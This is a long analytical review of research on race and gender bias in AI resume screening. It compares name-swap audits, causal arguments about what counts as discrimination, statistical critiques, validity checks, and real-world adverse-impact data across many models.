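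Unlike in the other tests, the models wrote the resumes as well as scoring them, so resumes for men and women could differ in wording. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the assigned gender 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Asking the models to be gender-neutral left much of the bias in place. Giving them more details of education and experience reduced some of the differences in wording.

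### Did newer models reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the bias changed direction because developers changed their post-training methods. In post-training, a model already trained on a large body of text learns to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. On this view, GPT-3.5 reproduced the bias in its training text, later post-training pushed models towards favouring minorities and women, and more recent methods have brought them closer to neutral.

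The test is good evidence that the models differ. The names, jobs and prompt can't by themselves explain why GPT-3.5 favoured White names, since every later model received the same ones. All thirteen later models also have negative race gaps. If each were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 8,192. The actual chance is somewhat higher, because the models share much of the same training text and saw the same names.

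But the test doesn't show that post-training caused the change. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5, differs from the later ones in its training text, its design and how often it answers yes, as well as in its post-training. Because GPT-3.5 had also been through post-training, the explanation would have to be a change in post-training methods, which Gao and colleagues did not measure. A more direct test would compare open models before and after post-training, using the same applications. Many developers publish both versions.

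Other tests of models from 2023 don't show a consistent bias towards White applicants. In the email study by An, Acquaye and colleagues, Llama 2 13B favoured different groups depending on how the prompt described the applicant's qualifications. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues that found no detectable racial or gender bias in a few models. Gao and colleagues object that the study's resumes differed in education and experience, which made an effect of race harder to isolate. Those differences could have hidden a small bias, if there was one.

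As further support, Gao and colleagues report that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women, as they would if one change in training had caused both. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the race and gender gaps in the table is about 0.31, but without GPT-3.5 it is −0.07, which is practically zero. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gender gap but no significant race gap, and Llama 3.1 8B has the largest race gap but only a modest gender gap. The later models show little sign that a single mechanism produced both reversals.

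The return to neutrality is also doubtful, because it holds for OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini, but not for the whole group. The average advantage for Black names was 1.0 points among the 2024 models, 0.5 among the 2025 models and 0.9 among the 2026 models. Three of the four 2026 models significantly favoured Black names. One of them, Qwen3.5-397B, was also among the five models in Vohra and Ravikiran's September 2026 test, which found no significant racial gap.

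### The same model in different tests

If each model's bias had a fixed direction, the model should favour the same gender in every test. The table compares three tests that share some models. The yes-or-no results come from Gao and colleagues and the Japanese scores from *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. The salary results, with the model acting as an ordinary recruiter, come from the experiment in which Keita and colleagues separated the name, honorific and pronouns from the rest of the wording.

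| Model | Yes or no, US | Score, Japan | Salary estimate, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | women | not tested | no detectable gap |
| Llama 3.1 8B | women | not tested | men |
| DeepSeek-V3 or V3.1 | women | women | men |
| Llama 3.3 70B | women | no significant gap | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no significant gap | women | not tested |

Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to advance a woman to an interview but estimated a higher salary for a man with the same resume. The two versions of DeepSeek did the same. These results are compatible because a model trained on text about actual pay may predict lower pay for women even if it rates them as equally or better qualified. An employer who used one model both to select applicants and to suggest their pay could therefore favor women in selection and men in pay, and a test of selection alone would reveal only the first bias.

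The model's age can't explain these differences, since each row describes the same model or two closely related versions. Karvonen and Marks found that changing the prompt can also change the gap within a single model. A comparison between model generations is therefore convincing only when it uses the same question and the same applicants for every model, as in the test by Gao and colleagues. Even then, it shows only how the models differ on that question.

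### Are embedding models more biased than chat models?

An embedding model compares texts and isn't asked to judge an applicant, so any training that teaches chat models to give fair answers might not affect how embedding models rank resumes. This could explain why the models Wilson and Caliskan tested favored White names while later chat models did not. The embedding models that Seshadri and colleagues tested also put Black versions of resumes at a disadvantage, though this may be partly because those versions listed less relevant activities.

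The gender results give less support to this explanation if Pin's account of the erratum is right. The embedding models would then have favoured women, as most chat models do, and the apparent difference between the two kinds of model would have come from a mistake in one study.

The embedding models' preference for White names also depended on the rest of the text. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each resume down to a name and a job title, the models favored White names in 17 of the 27 race tests and Black names in nine. They describe the shorter resumes as producing more bias, because more of the tests showed a significant preference and the gaps in selection were larger. But the models favored White names less consistently than they did with full resumes.

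None of these studies tested an embedding model and a chat model on the same resumes and names, so it is hard to separate the effect of model type from the effects of other differences between the experiments. Many companies make both types, so a tester could have an embedding model and a chat model from the same developer rank the same applicants.

### How much depends on the job?

Occupation explains some of the gender results. If models follow occupational stereotypes, they should favour women for teaching jobs, since most American teachers are women. They did in the Texas test, which covered only teaching. *Who Gets the Callback?* found a similar pattern across many jobs. Rozado cites a 2024 study by Lippens in which ChatGPT's gender bias appeared in jobs that were unusual for the applicant's gender.

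The choice of jobs can then decide a study's average. Suppose women score 2 points lower than men in male-dominated jobs and 2 points higher in female-dominated ones. A study with 70% female-dominated jobs would report an average advantage for women of

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 points,

and a study with the proportions reversed would report an advantage for men of the same size. Both averages would be correct for the jobs tested, but neither would be a good guide for an employer hiring electricians.

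But stereotypes can't explain every result. Karvonen and Marks found that women came out ahead in information technology, a male-dominated field, and the models Rozado tested favoured women overall across 70 occupations. Some models may favour women in general, but more strongly for some jobs than others. Gao and colleagues could check for this by splitting their results by job title, since their postings for analysts, coordinators and assistants probably include both male-dominated and female-dominated work.

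Occupation explains the disagreement about race less well. Wilson and Caliskan found a preference for Black names only among secondary school teachers and one group of managers, and neither is among the occupations with the largest share of Black workers. Occupation also can't explain why results differ between models in a single study, since all the models evaluated applicants for the same jobs.

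### How much depends on the names?

Wilson and Caliskan's race results depended more on the choice of names than on anything else they varied. Their main test used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in training text as the Black names. When they kept the same models, resumes and jobs but used White names about as rare as the Black ones, the results favored Black names in 14 of the 27 tests and White names in only six.

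The models seem to have rewarded common names, and most common American names belong mainly to White people, so the 85.1% can't be read simply as a preference for White applicants. Such a model could still harm Black applicants. If employers used it, applicants called Latisha would lose out to applicants called Katie, whether because of race or because the name is rare. But a White applicant with a rare name might lose out too, and training the model to ignore race might not help either of them.

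The matched names are an imperfect comparison. They include Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older man, and Rebeca, the usual Spanish spelling of Rebecca. Counting how often a name appears in a collection of text can also pick up other meanings of the word. May is the most common of the sample names that Wilson and Caliskan list, presumably because the count includes the month.

Rarity alone doesn't explain the result for Black men, either. Black women's names were about as rare as Black men's, so if rarity were the only problem, the two groups should have done about equally badly against White names of their own gender. Instead, Black women's names won seven tests and lost 13, while Black men's names lost all 27. Black women's names also beat Black men's in most of the direct comparisons. Something else about the Black men's names, such as the combination of race and gender they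 suggest, must have lowered their rankings further.

The number of tokens in a name may matter too. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) examines search models that compare texts token by token instead of using one embedding for the whole text. In its list of 60 names, 16 of the 18 Black names split into more than one token, compared with 8 of the 18 White names, so a penalty for split names would look like racial bias. The list includes Lakisha, Jamal, Emily and Todd, which many other tests have borrowed from Bertrand and Mullainathan.

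A penalty for rare names probably doesn't explain the newer results in favour of Black names. Gao and colleagues took the names they tested from the older field experiments, and the distinctively Black ones are likely to be rarer. If later models also penalised rare names, the penalty would have worked against Black applicants and made the reversal look smaller than it was.

### How much is error?

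The reported bug in Wilson and Caliskan's code would be the clearest case of a mistake making tests disagree. If the report is right, researchers could spend a long time trying to explain why embedding models favour men and chat models favour women when the bug created that difference. Apparent copying mistakes in FAIRE's tables and a scheduling error in Vohra and Ravikiran's test also produced false effects.

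A wrong sign is especially hard to notice in this field because either direction is believable. A preference for men matches the history of discrimination in hiring, and a preference for women matches many recent tests of chat models. Testers can guard against this error by running the analysis on invented scores in which the women's versions are all 5 points higher and confirming that the result shows an advantage for women. They can also check whether the overall result agrees with the results for each race, which would have raised doubts about the original gender figures in 2024.

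## Is the effect of a name the effect of race or gender?

Testers change the name on a resume and then report a result about race or gender. Such a result could support the claim that the model responds to the name itself, that it responds to the group the name suggests, or that it discriminates by race or gender.

In a well-run experiment, the two versions of the resume differ only in the name, so a score difference larger than the model's random variation must come from the name. This shows that the model responds to race or gender only if nothing else about the name, such as its rarity or the social class it suggests, explains the difference. Calling the difference discrimination also assumes that the two applicants should have received the same score, which is a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from the scores.

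Some evidence can support the inference that a name's effect is an effect of race or gender. If a gap appears across hundreds of names, and the model identifies the intended group when asked, a few odd names are unlikely to explain the gap. Karvonen and Marks provide stronger evidence, because they nearly closed the gaps by making changes inside the models. But they located the models' internal representation of the difference between Black and white people by comparing texts about the two groups, so that representation may include class or anything else that varied between the texts.

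### Changing what the reader perceives

Some statisticians question whether race can be called a cause at all, because a cause in an experiment is something a researcher could change, and nobody can change an applicant's race on the day of the application. Most of what a resume lists also happened after the applicant's race was set. Someone who had grown up as a member of another race might have attended other schools and held other jobs, so a comparison that holds schooling constant leaves out part of the effect of race.

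Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, address both problems by studying the perception of race instead of race itself. The employer is then the subject of the experiment, and the treatment is the race the employer perceives. The applicant's schooling and work history come before the employer perceives race, so the researcher can hold them constant.

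Greiner (2007) adds in *Timing Is Everything* that this works only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for whatever happened earlier. The law typically doesn't hold an employer responsible for discrimination in an applicant's school. But we might not let a university justify spending less on women's sports by pointing to its female students' lower interest, if earlier stereotyping shaped that interest.

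This account suits language models well, since a researcher controls everything the model reads and can show it both versions. But it assumes that the effect of perceiving a group does not depend on how the reader came to perceive it. That assumption looks doubtful, because in FAIRE, GPT-4o's ratings rose far more for an Asian activity than for an Asian name. A tester can therefore report the effect of a group as signalled by a name, but not the effect of perceived race in general.

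*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a collection of elements, some of which a researcher can change. They recommend two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue, as name tests do. The other compares members of one group who differ in a single element, such as two Black applicants whose first names suggest different backgrounds.

The elements of race can matter to different degrees. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, quote research in which skin tone explained more economic variation than racial category in Haiti, while racial category played a larger role in Guatemala. On this view, a name test measures one element of race, and a scorer that ignored names might still respond to dialect or neighbourhood. The effects of the elements can't simply be added up to give "the effect of race", because the elements overlap.

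### The objection to "all else equal"

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the usual causal question as whether someone would have been treated better if only their race had been different. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this question rests on a misunderstanding of race. If race is a product of history and social practice, it isn't a trait like freckles that a researcher can change while everything else stays the same, and it also affects what the rest of the application means.

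Kohler-Hausmann's main example is a high school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left large differences in average quality between schools in Black and white neighbourhoods, so an employer may read the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. A researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school instead, but that would also tell the employer something about the applicant. Similarly, a man and a woman who apply in identical skirts are not identical candidates, because a skirt means something different on a man than on a woman.

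A degree from a historically Black college or a women's college is a qualification that also signals the applicant's race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues therefore replaced every applicant's real college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities, chosen at random. This made the versions of each resume comparable, but it also meant that the test could not detect a penalty for having attended a historically Black college.

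Kohler-Hausmann calls correspondence experiments important and valuable, but argues that they persuade us because most people already agree that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment, not because they isolate race.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) gives the best reply. A researcher who sends out resumes as Emily and Lakisha is changing a signal, and doesn't claim to change anyone's race. The result is informative because readers normally learn something about race from that signal. The researcher has to argue that the names differ only in what they convey about race, but doesn't need a settled theory of what race is. This approach is compatible with the view that race is socially constructed.

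*What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* argues that perceiving race and perceiving other relevant features often can't be separated, even in principle. If a reader who sees a Black name thereby sees the diploma as less reliable, the reaction has no separate "race" part to measure.

For resume scoring, this objection only slightly weakens the claim that the model responds to the group. A model that gives less credit for a diploma under a Black name is responding to the group, even if the name matters only through how the diploma is scored. A tester can measure this effect by including the same credential under both names and comparing how many points it adds to each score.

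The objection matters more for the claim of discrimination. Unfairness is easy to judge when a test varies names. It is harder to judge when the test varies activities, which may also be real qualifications, or when the gap favours a group that has historically faced discrimination, as in many of the 2024–2026 results. If discrimination simply means different treatment because of race, a two-point advantage for Black names is as discriminatory as a two-point advantage for White ones. On Kohler-Hausmann's account, the difference alone doesn't establish discrimination, and one also has to say why it is wrong. Employers in the United States can't rely on that distinction for legal protection, because Title VII protects applicants of every race.

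### Race or family background?

Weinberger's condition, that the names differ only in what they convey about race, is hard to meet. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, found that names had become a strong signal of socioeconomic status among Black Americans born in the previous two decades, which had not been true before. Those people are now mostly in their twenties, thirties and early forties, so the finding covers a large share of today's applicants. Kreisman and Smith (2023), in *Distinctively Black Names and Educational Outcomes*, used records of more than three million Black students and found that those with more distinctively Black names had lower test scores and were less likely to complete college, even after adjustment for background characteristics. This correlation doesn't show that the names caused the outcomes, but a model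 could learn it from text.

Fryer and Levitt also found that a distinctively Black name had no negative causal effect on how people's lives turned out. This seems to conflict with the callback experiments, but Fryer and Levitt argue that the findings can be reconciled. One possibility is that a discriminating employer who doesn't learn an applicant's race from the resume learns it at the interview and rejects the applicant then, so the name affects only the timing of the rejection.

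Choosing the names most typical of each race and gender can make it harder to separate the effect of race or gender from that of class, because such names probably signal class strongly too. Gaebler and colleagues chose names this way. They trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from 100,000 names in North Carolina's voter file, then used it to pick the 20 names most typical of each group.

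Suppose a resume scores 70 under a White name that suggests well-educated parents and 66 under a Black name that suggests parents with little education. Testing two more kinds of name would show which signal matters. The table gives the scores expected under each of four explanations.

| What the name suggests | Race alone | Parental education alone | Half each | Only the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
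| White, more educated parents | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| White, less educated parents | 70 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Black, more educated parents | 66 | 70 | 68 | 70 |
| Black, less educated parents | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

The original test used only the names in the top and bottom rows, for which all four explanations predict the same scores. Scores for the names in the middle rows can distinguish the explanations. The tester needs many names of each kind, and has to check that the model associates each name with the intended race and level of parental education.

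That check matters because Black names that suggest educated parents tend to be harder to recognise as Black. If the model responded to race alone but recognised only 60% of those names as Black, their average score would be 70 − 0.6 × 4 = 67.6 instead of 66. The tester would wrongly attribute the 1.6-point difference to parental education. Giving all the Black versions a distinctively Black surname, such as Washington, would make the racial signal more equal.

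Even when a test clearly shows an effect of race, the model might be lowering Black applicants' scores because it associates them with less educated parents. To check, the tester could add an application-form answer to every version stating that both parents have degrees. If the gap disappeared, that association was probably the cause. A placebo answer, such as the town where the parents live, would show whether any mention of parents has the same effect.

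This design works better with models than with people. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry* explains that recipients in email experiments see the sender's name before they open the message and the other details only afterwards. Some people therefore see the racial cue but not the rest. A model receives the whole application in one prompt.

A scorer might penalize a name because it suggests the applicant's race or because it suggests their social class, such as how educated their parents are. Either would be a flaw in the scorer. The resume already states the applicant's own education, so a penalty for inferred parental education is hard to justify, and it would fall mainly on groups whose names are associated with less educated parents. But the two penalties call for different remedies, because training a model to ignore race might leave a penalty for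 class in place.

### Unequal spread at the cutoff

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a separate criticism in 1993. They showed that a test that records only a decision can indicate discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists, if qualities the researcher doesn't observe vary more in one group than in the other. Paper resumes don't fully solve this, because employers still form expectations about qualities a resume leaves out, and may expect them to vary more in one group.

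Let *q* be how far a resume stands above or below the employer's cutoff. Let γ be the employer's bias for or against a group, and σ the standard deviation of everything else that enters the judgement, which averages zero in both groups. If those other factors follow a bell curve, the callback rate is

Φ((*q* + γ) / σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The table uses invented numbers.

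| Group | Weak resume (*q* = −1) | Strong resume (*q* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| A: σ = 1, no bias | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| B: σ = 1.5, no bias | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| B: σ = 1.5, bias of −0.5 | 15.9% | 63.1% |

When the employer is unbiased, group B does better with weak resumes and worse with strong ones. This is because a weak resume passes only after a good surprise, a strong one fails only after a bad surprise, and surprises are larger in group B. In the last row, the employer is biased against group B, but a test with only weak resumes would show identical callback rates.

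David Neumark published a correction in 2012 that uses resumes of varying quality. Between the weak and the strong resume, group A's value of (*q* + γ) / σ rises from −1 to +1, a change of 2. In the biased case, group B's value rises from −1 to +0.33, a change of 1.33. If a better resume is worth the same to the employer in both groups, group B's smaller change must come from a wider spread, with a σ that is 2 / 1.33 = 1.5 times group A's. Halfway between the two resumes, where *q* = 0, group B's value is −0.33. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives −0.5, the employer's actual bias.

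The correction assumes that employers value a better resume equally for both groups, which is not true in Kohler-Hausmann's diploma example. An employer who gives Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications would also respond less to a better resume from them, and Neumark's method would wrongly measure this as a wider spread.

Much of the criticism doesn't apply when a language model gives scores, because the average score difference doesn't involve a cutoff and a model that sees only the resume can't react to an applicant's manner. The cutoff problem returns with yes-or-no answers and shortlists, because a model's judgements may vary more under one group's names. Even then, if the model accepts a resume under one name and consistently rejects it under another, the name changed the decision. But the gap might differ in size, or even direction, among stronger or weaker applicants.

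A tester can examine that directly by using weak, borderline and strong resumes and asking for scores as well as decisions. If one group leads among the weak resumes and the other among the strong ones, a uniform bias can't explain the result. The tester can use the scores to check whether their spread differs between the groups or whether the model gives the groups different credit for the same qualifications.

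### PopResume

Name tests give every group the same qualifications, but real groups of applicants differ in theirs. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built resumes that keep those differences, then tried to separate the reasons for a gap in scores. They took the gender, race, age, state and education of employed people aged 18 to 44 from American survey data, and years of experience from a second survey. They used fixed rules to turn each profile into a resume, producing 60,884 resumes for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

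Yu and colleagues divide the total effect of gender on the score into three parts:

total = direct + qualifications + proxies.

The qualifications are education and experience, and the proxies are name and address. The direct part is how much the score would change if gender changed and all four stayed the same. An employer may be able to defend a gap that comes from qualifications as a business necessity, but not one that comes from names. The size of each indirect part can depend on whether the qualifications or the proxies change first, so the researchers average over both orders.

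The table shows the gender results for accountants. The scale runs from 0 to 100, a positive number favours men, and parentheses mark estimates that are not significant. The last column is the sum of the direct and proxy estimates.

| Model | Total | Qualifications | Direct | Proxies | Direct plus proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.34 | +2.02 | +3.37 | −3.05 | +0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | +2.39 | (−0.11) | (+0.97) | (+1.52) | +2.50 |
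| GPT-4o-mini | +1.18 | +1.59 | +2.22 | −2.63 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.08 | +2.03 | +5.25 | −6.21 | −0.96 |

Yu and colleagues ran 120 such analyses, covering gender and race, five jobs, and resumes presented as text, as images, and as images with a photo. In 80 of them, the resume didn't state the applicant's race or gender, yet 49 of those showed a significant direct effect. The researchers conclude that the models inferred the group from details such as names and used it in the score.

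That interpretation conflicts with the paper's own definitions. If a model infers gender from a name, the effect occurs through the name and should be counted with the proxies. These resumes have no photo, so gender can affect their content only through education, experience, name and address. If those four stay the same, the resume doesn't change, and the true direct effect must be zero. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in 80 tests, so most of the 49 significant results probably reflect a problem with the method.

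One likely cause is that the analysis replaces each first name with a broad category, such as "male-typical", and reduces education to three levels. Differences within a category, such as between a high school diploma and some college, can then show up as direct effects. The other likely cause is that the data contain few women with male-typical names, so the method can hardly separate the effect of being male from the effect of having a man's name. Large direct and proxy estimates with opposite signs, like Gemini's +5.25 and −6.21, are typical of this problem.

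The sum of the two is more trustworthy, because errors in dividing the effect between them cancel out. For GPT-4o-mini, it suggests that men scored higher because of their qualifications, while the rest of the effect slightly favoured women. The name test by Gao and colleagues also favoured women. The sum still depends on the qualifications estimate, which is less precise because education is divided into only three broad levels.

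A direct effect is possible when the resume includes a photo, because the photo shows gender and race but isn't one of the listed proxies. Adding photos noticeably increased the estimated direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

PopResume is less suited to studying names and race. It chooses first names by gender and age only, so a Black woman is no more likely than a White woman of the same age to be called Lakisha. Surnames indicate race instead, but the analysis counts a surname as Black only if more than half of the people who have it are Black. Just under half of people named Williams are Black, so that surname counts as neutral.

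Deciding which factors are qualifications and which are proxies is also a judgement, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, whether years of experience are a fair reason for a gap depends on the job and on why one group has fewer of them. Phenomenal World (2019) points out that methods of this kind still switch race from white to black on a diagram and trace the consequences, the step Kohler-Hausmann objects to.

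A tester could measure the name's part of the proxy effect without these statistical difficulties by giving each PopResume applicant a name typical of the other gender, changing nothing else and scoring the resume again. Comparing the result with the published proxy estimates would show how far the method behind those estimates can be trusted.

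## Can a resume scorer pass these tests and still disadvantage a group?

A scorer that gives a resume the same score under every name can still select fewer applicants from one group. It may penalise something that is more common in that group, such as a career break or a degree from a less famous college. A scorer can also pass a name test because it barely distinguishes good resumes from bad ones, in which case its equal scores are weak evidence of fairness. Testers need other methods to find either problem.

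### A penalty that applies under every name

Suppose a scorer takes points off for any career break longer than a year. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Of the applicants without a break, 50% pass the cutoff, and of those with one, 10% pass. If 40% of women and 10% of men have had a break, the pass rates are

women: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

men: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%.

The impact ratio is 34 / 46 ≈ 0.74, below the four-fifths mark. A name test would show no difference, because each resume has the same work history under both names. Removing the names wouldn't change the ratio, since the scorer never used them.

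A tester can measure this kind of penalty by adding the same career break to every base resume and seeing how far the scores drop. If the break lowers scores by 10 points, and breaks are 30 percentage points more common among women, the penalty lowers women's average score by about 3 points relative to men's. The same method works for colleges or styles of wording if the tester knows how common each is in each group.

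The calculation doesn't show whether the penalty is fair. If people who have taken a career break do the job as well as others, the employer is turning away good applicants for no reason. But some penalty may be reasonable in a job where recent practice matters, such as surgery.

### Scorers that can't tell resumes apart

A scorer that gave every applicant 80 out of 100 would show no bias in any name test, but it would be useless for choosing between applicants. Testers also need to measure validity, which here means whether the scorer prefers better-qualified applicants and ignores details irrelevant to the job.

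*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tests both whether a model picks the more qualified candidate and whether it favors a group when candidates are equally qualified. Castleman, Shen and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions and used two language models to write resumes that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made weaker versions with one to three required qualifications removed, and stronger versions with one to three preferred qualifications added. In each pair of unequal resumes, one had every qualification the other had and at least one more, so the right choice was clear. They also made equally qualified pairs by rewording a resume and adding names, or awards and affiliations, that suggested Black or White men or women. For these pairs, the right answer was to choose neither.

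The first two columns of figures show how often six of the nine models picked the better candidate, averaged over the resumes written by two models. The last column shows how often they declined to choose between equally qualified software engineers.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Equal pairs left tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 98.5% | 98% |
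| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 91.5% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 77% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 70B's ties are poor evidence that it ignores race and gender, even though it looks as even-handed as Claude Sonnet 4 in the last column. Llama often called a tie whether or not the candidates were equal. When the two were one qualification apart, it picked the better candidate less than half the time, and in 94% of its errors it chose neither. Claude's ties are better evidence because it usually chose a candidate when one was better qualified.

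Even an accurate model could treat groups unequally. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the models tended to pick White men least often from pairs of equally qualified candidates. The differences were negligible for GPT-5 but not for Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model in the study. When one candidate was better qualified, the models overrated candidates from each group at similar rates, so the preference appeared mainly when candidates were equally qualified.

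These accuracy figures are probably too high for real hiring. On anonymised resumes that people posted to Reddit, the models picked the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average. Real applicants also rarely differ so neatly, since one may have more experience and the other a better degree. But the task does resemble some commercial screening. According to the conference version of *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, the recruiting company Greenhouse sells a feature that scores applicants against required and "nice-to-have" qualifications.

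### A chatbot that liked almost everyone

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Kevin Webster tested the free versions of eight AI chatbots, 13 variants in all, for bias and competence. He wrote a strong resume for a finance director job, a middling one for a human resources manager job and a weak one for a senior fraud prevention job. The chatbots scored each resume from 1 to 100 with 18 different names and with the name redacted. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

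Grok 3 looked almost perfectly neutral in the name test. For the finance and HR resumes, its average score for every combination of race and gender matched its average for the redacted version. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the weak resume 8 to 24 points lower when it had a name, with the smallest drop for White women's names and the largest for Hispanic women's. Each combination had only three names and each job only one resume, so some of these differences may come from particular names.

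Webster then submitted the redacted resumes for the wrong jobs. The table shows average scores for the HR manager's job.

| Resume | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 83 | 92 |
| Call-centre and banking manager | 61 | 92 |
| Finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Whether the resume matched the job explained 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores across all the jobs, and none of the variation in Grok's. In another test, Webster wrote two resumes for a service worker applying to be a finance director. One was well written but irrelevant. The other was full of financial terms used meaninglessly, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the first a 15 and the second a 92. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both resumes low scores.

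Webster calls this kind of result an "illusion of neutrality" because the model seems fair only when nobody checks whether it can judge resumes. That is a good reason to distrust Grok's result in the name test, but it slightly understates what Grok could do. Grok gave the plainly irrelevant resume a very low score, and all 13 variants gave significantly different scores to the strong, middling and weak resumes. Grok seems to have given higher scores for business vocabulary.

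A scorer that rewards resumes for repeating terms from the job description could pass these tests and still disadvantage a group. Applicants who have had career advice are more likely to know to repeat those terms. If fewer people in one group get such advice, fewer of them will pass the screening, whatever names are on their resumes.

A competence check, which tests whether a model responds to missing qualifications, can also make a finding of no bias more convincing. Roy and colleagues compared Indian surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, historically disadvantaged groups that India's constitution protects, with other surnames. They found no significant overall effect on four models' scores or shortlisting decisions. The result for scores is more informative because the models' scores had responded to missing qualifications more reliably than their shortlisting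 decisions had. One model, MiniMax-M3, identified only 26% of the missing qualifications when asked about each one directly.

Another check is to include applicants who clearly don't fit the job. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, do this in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) to test whether a demographic cue moves unqualified applicants up as well as whether it moves qualified ones down.

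### Four million real applications

Researchers rarely see how a vendor's software treats real applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed almost 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All of them went through one vendor, pymetrics, whose software scored applicants on online games instead of using language models to read their resumes. The games were meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database, then used the model to recommend or reject applicants.

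Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then separately tested each position where enough applicants had stated their race. In 10.6% of positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions met the same standard for adverse impact, and they received 14.74% of applications.

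The pooled figure hid these gaps mainly because it averaged them with results from other positions. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the positions with adverse impact against them. The researchers calculate that 11,513 more of these would have succeeded at the most-selected group's rate, a gap of about 29 percentage points. These were about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications, so the gap comes to about 7 points when averaged over the total. That is close to the pooled gap of 5.8 points between White and Black applicants. The 29-point figure may be somewhat too high, because the positions with large measured gaps include some where chance made the gap look larger.

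These gaps arose even though the games didn't explicitly include demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model. Hiding names therefore doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. But a model that scores game results may behave quite differently from a language model that reads resumes, so the 25.87% is not an estimate for resume scoring. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, and many applied from outside the United States. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't say how much of the gap a perfectly accurate scorer would have produced.

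The same people also tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if each decision had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on Kline and colleagues' field experiment with 108 large employers and found about as many repeated rejections as independent decisions would produce. If many employers scored resumes with one language model, a penalty for a career break could likewise follow an applicant from job to job.

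### Real resumes with the names removed

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares nine language models with Match Score, a product of the hiring software company Eightfold, where all four authors work. The study used real resumes from about 10,000 pairings of a candidate with a job in 2023 and 2024. The researchers removed names, locations and contact details before the models rated each candidate's fit. They then set each model's cutoff at its median score and compared pass rates by the race and gender that candidates had declared.

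| Declared race | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Native American | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |

Match Score's lowest impact ratio was 0.957 for race and 0.906 for combinations of race and gender. Every language model fell below 0.8 for at least one combination. Some of the low ratios are uncertain. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 for race compares Native American candidates with Asian ones, and its margin of error is 0.07, so the true value could be above 0.8. GPT-4o passed Black candidates 96% as often as White ones. Llama 4 Maverick's result for Hispanic candidates is more worrying, because it passed them only 82% as often as White candidates and 71% as often as Asian ones.

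Anzenberg and colleagues suggest that the language models learned social biases from their training text, but their data can't confirm this. The names were removed, so the gaps must come from the rest of the resume. They could reflect real differences in qualifications, unfair weight on details that vary by group, or both. Match Score also passed more candidates than Llama did, which by itself tends to bring the impact ratio closer to 1.

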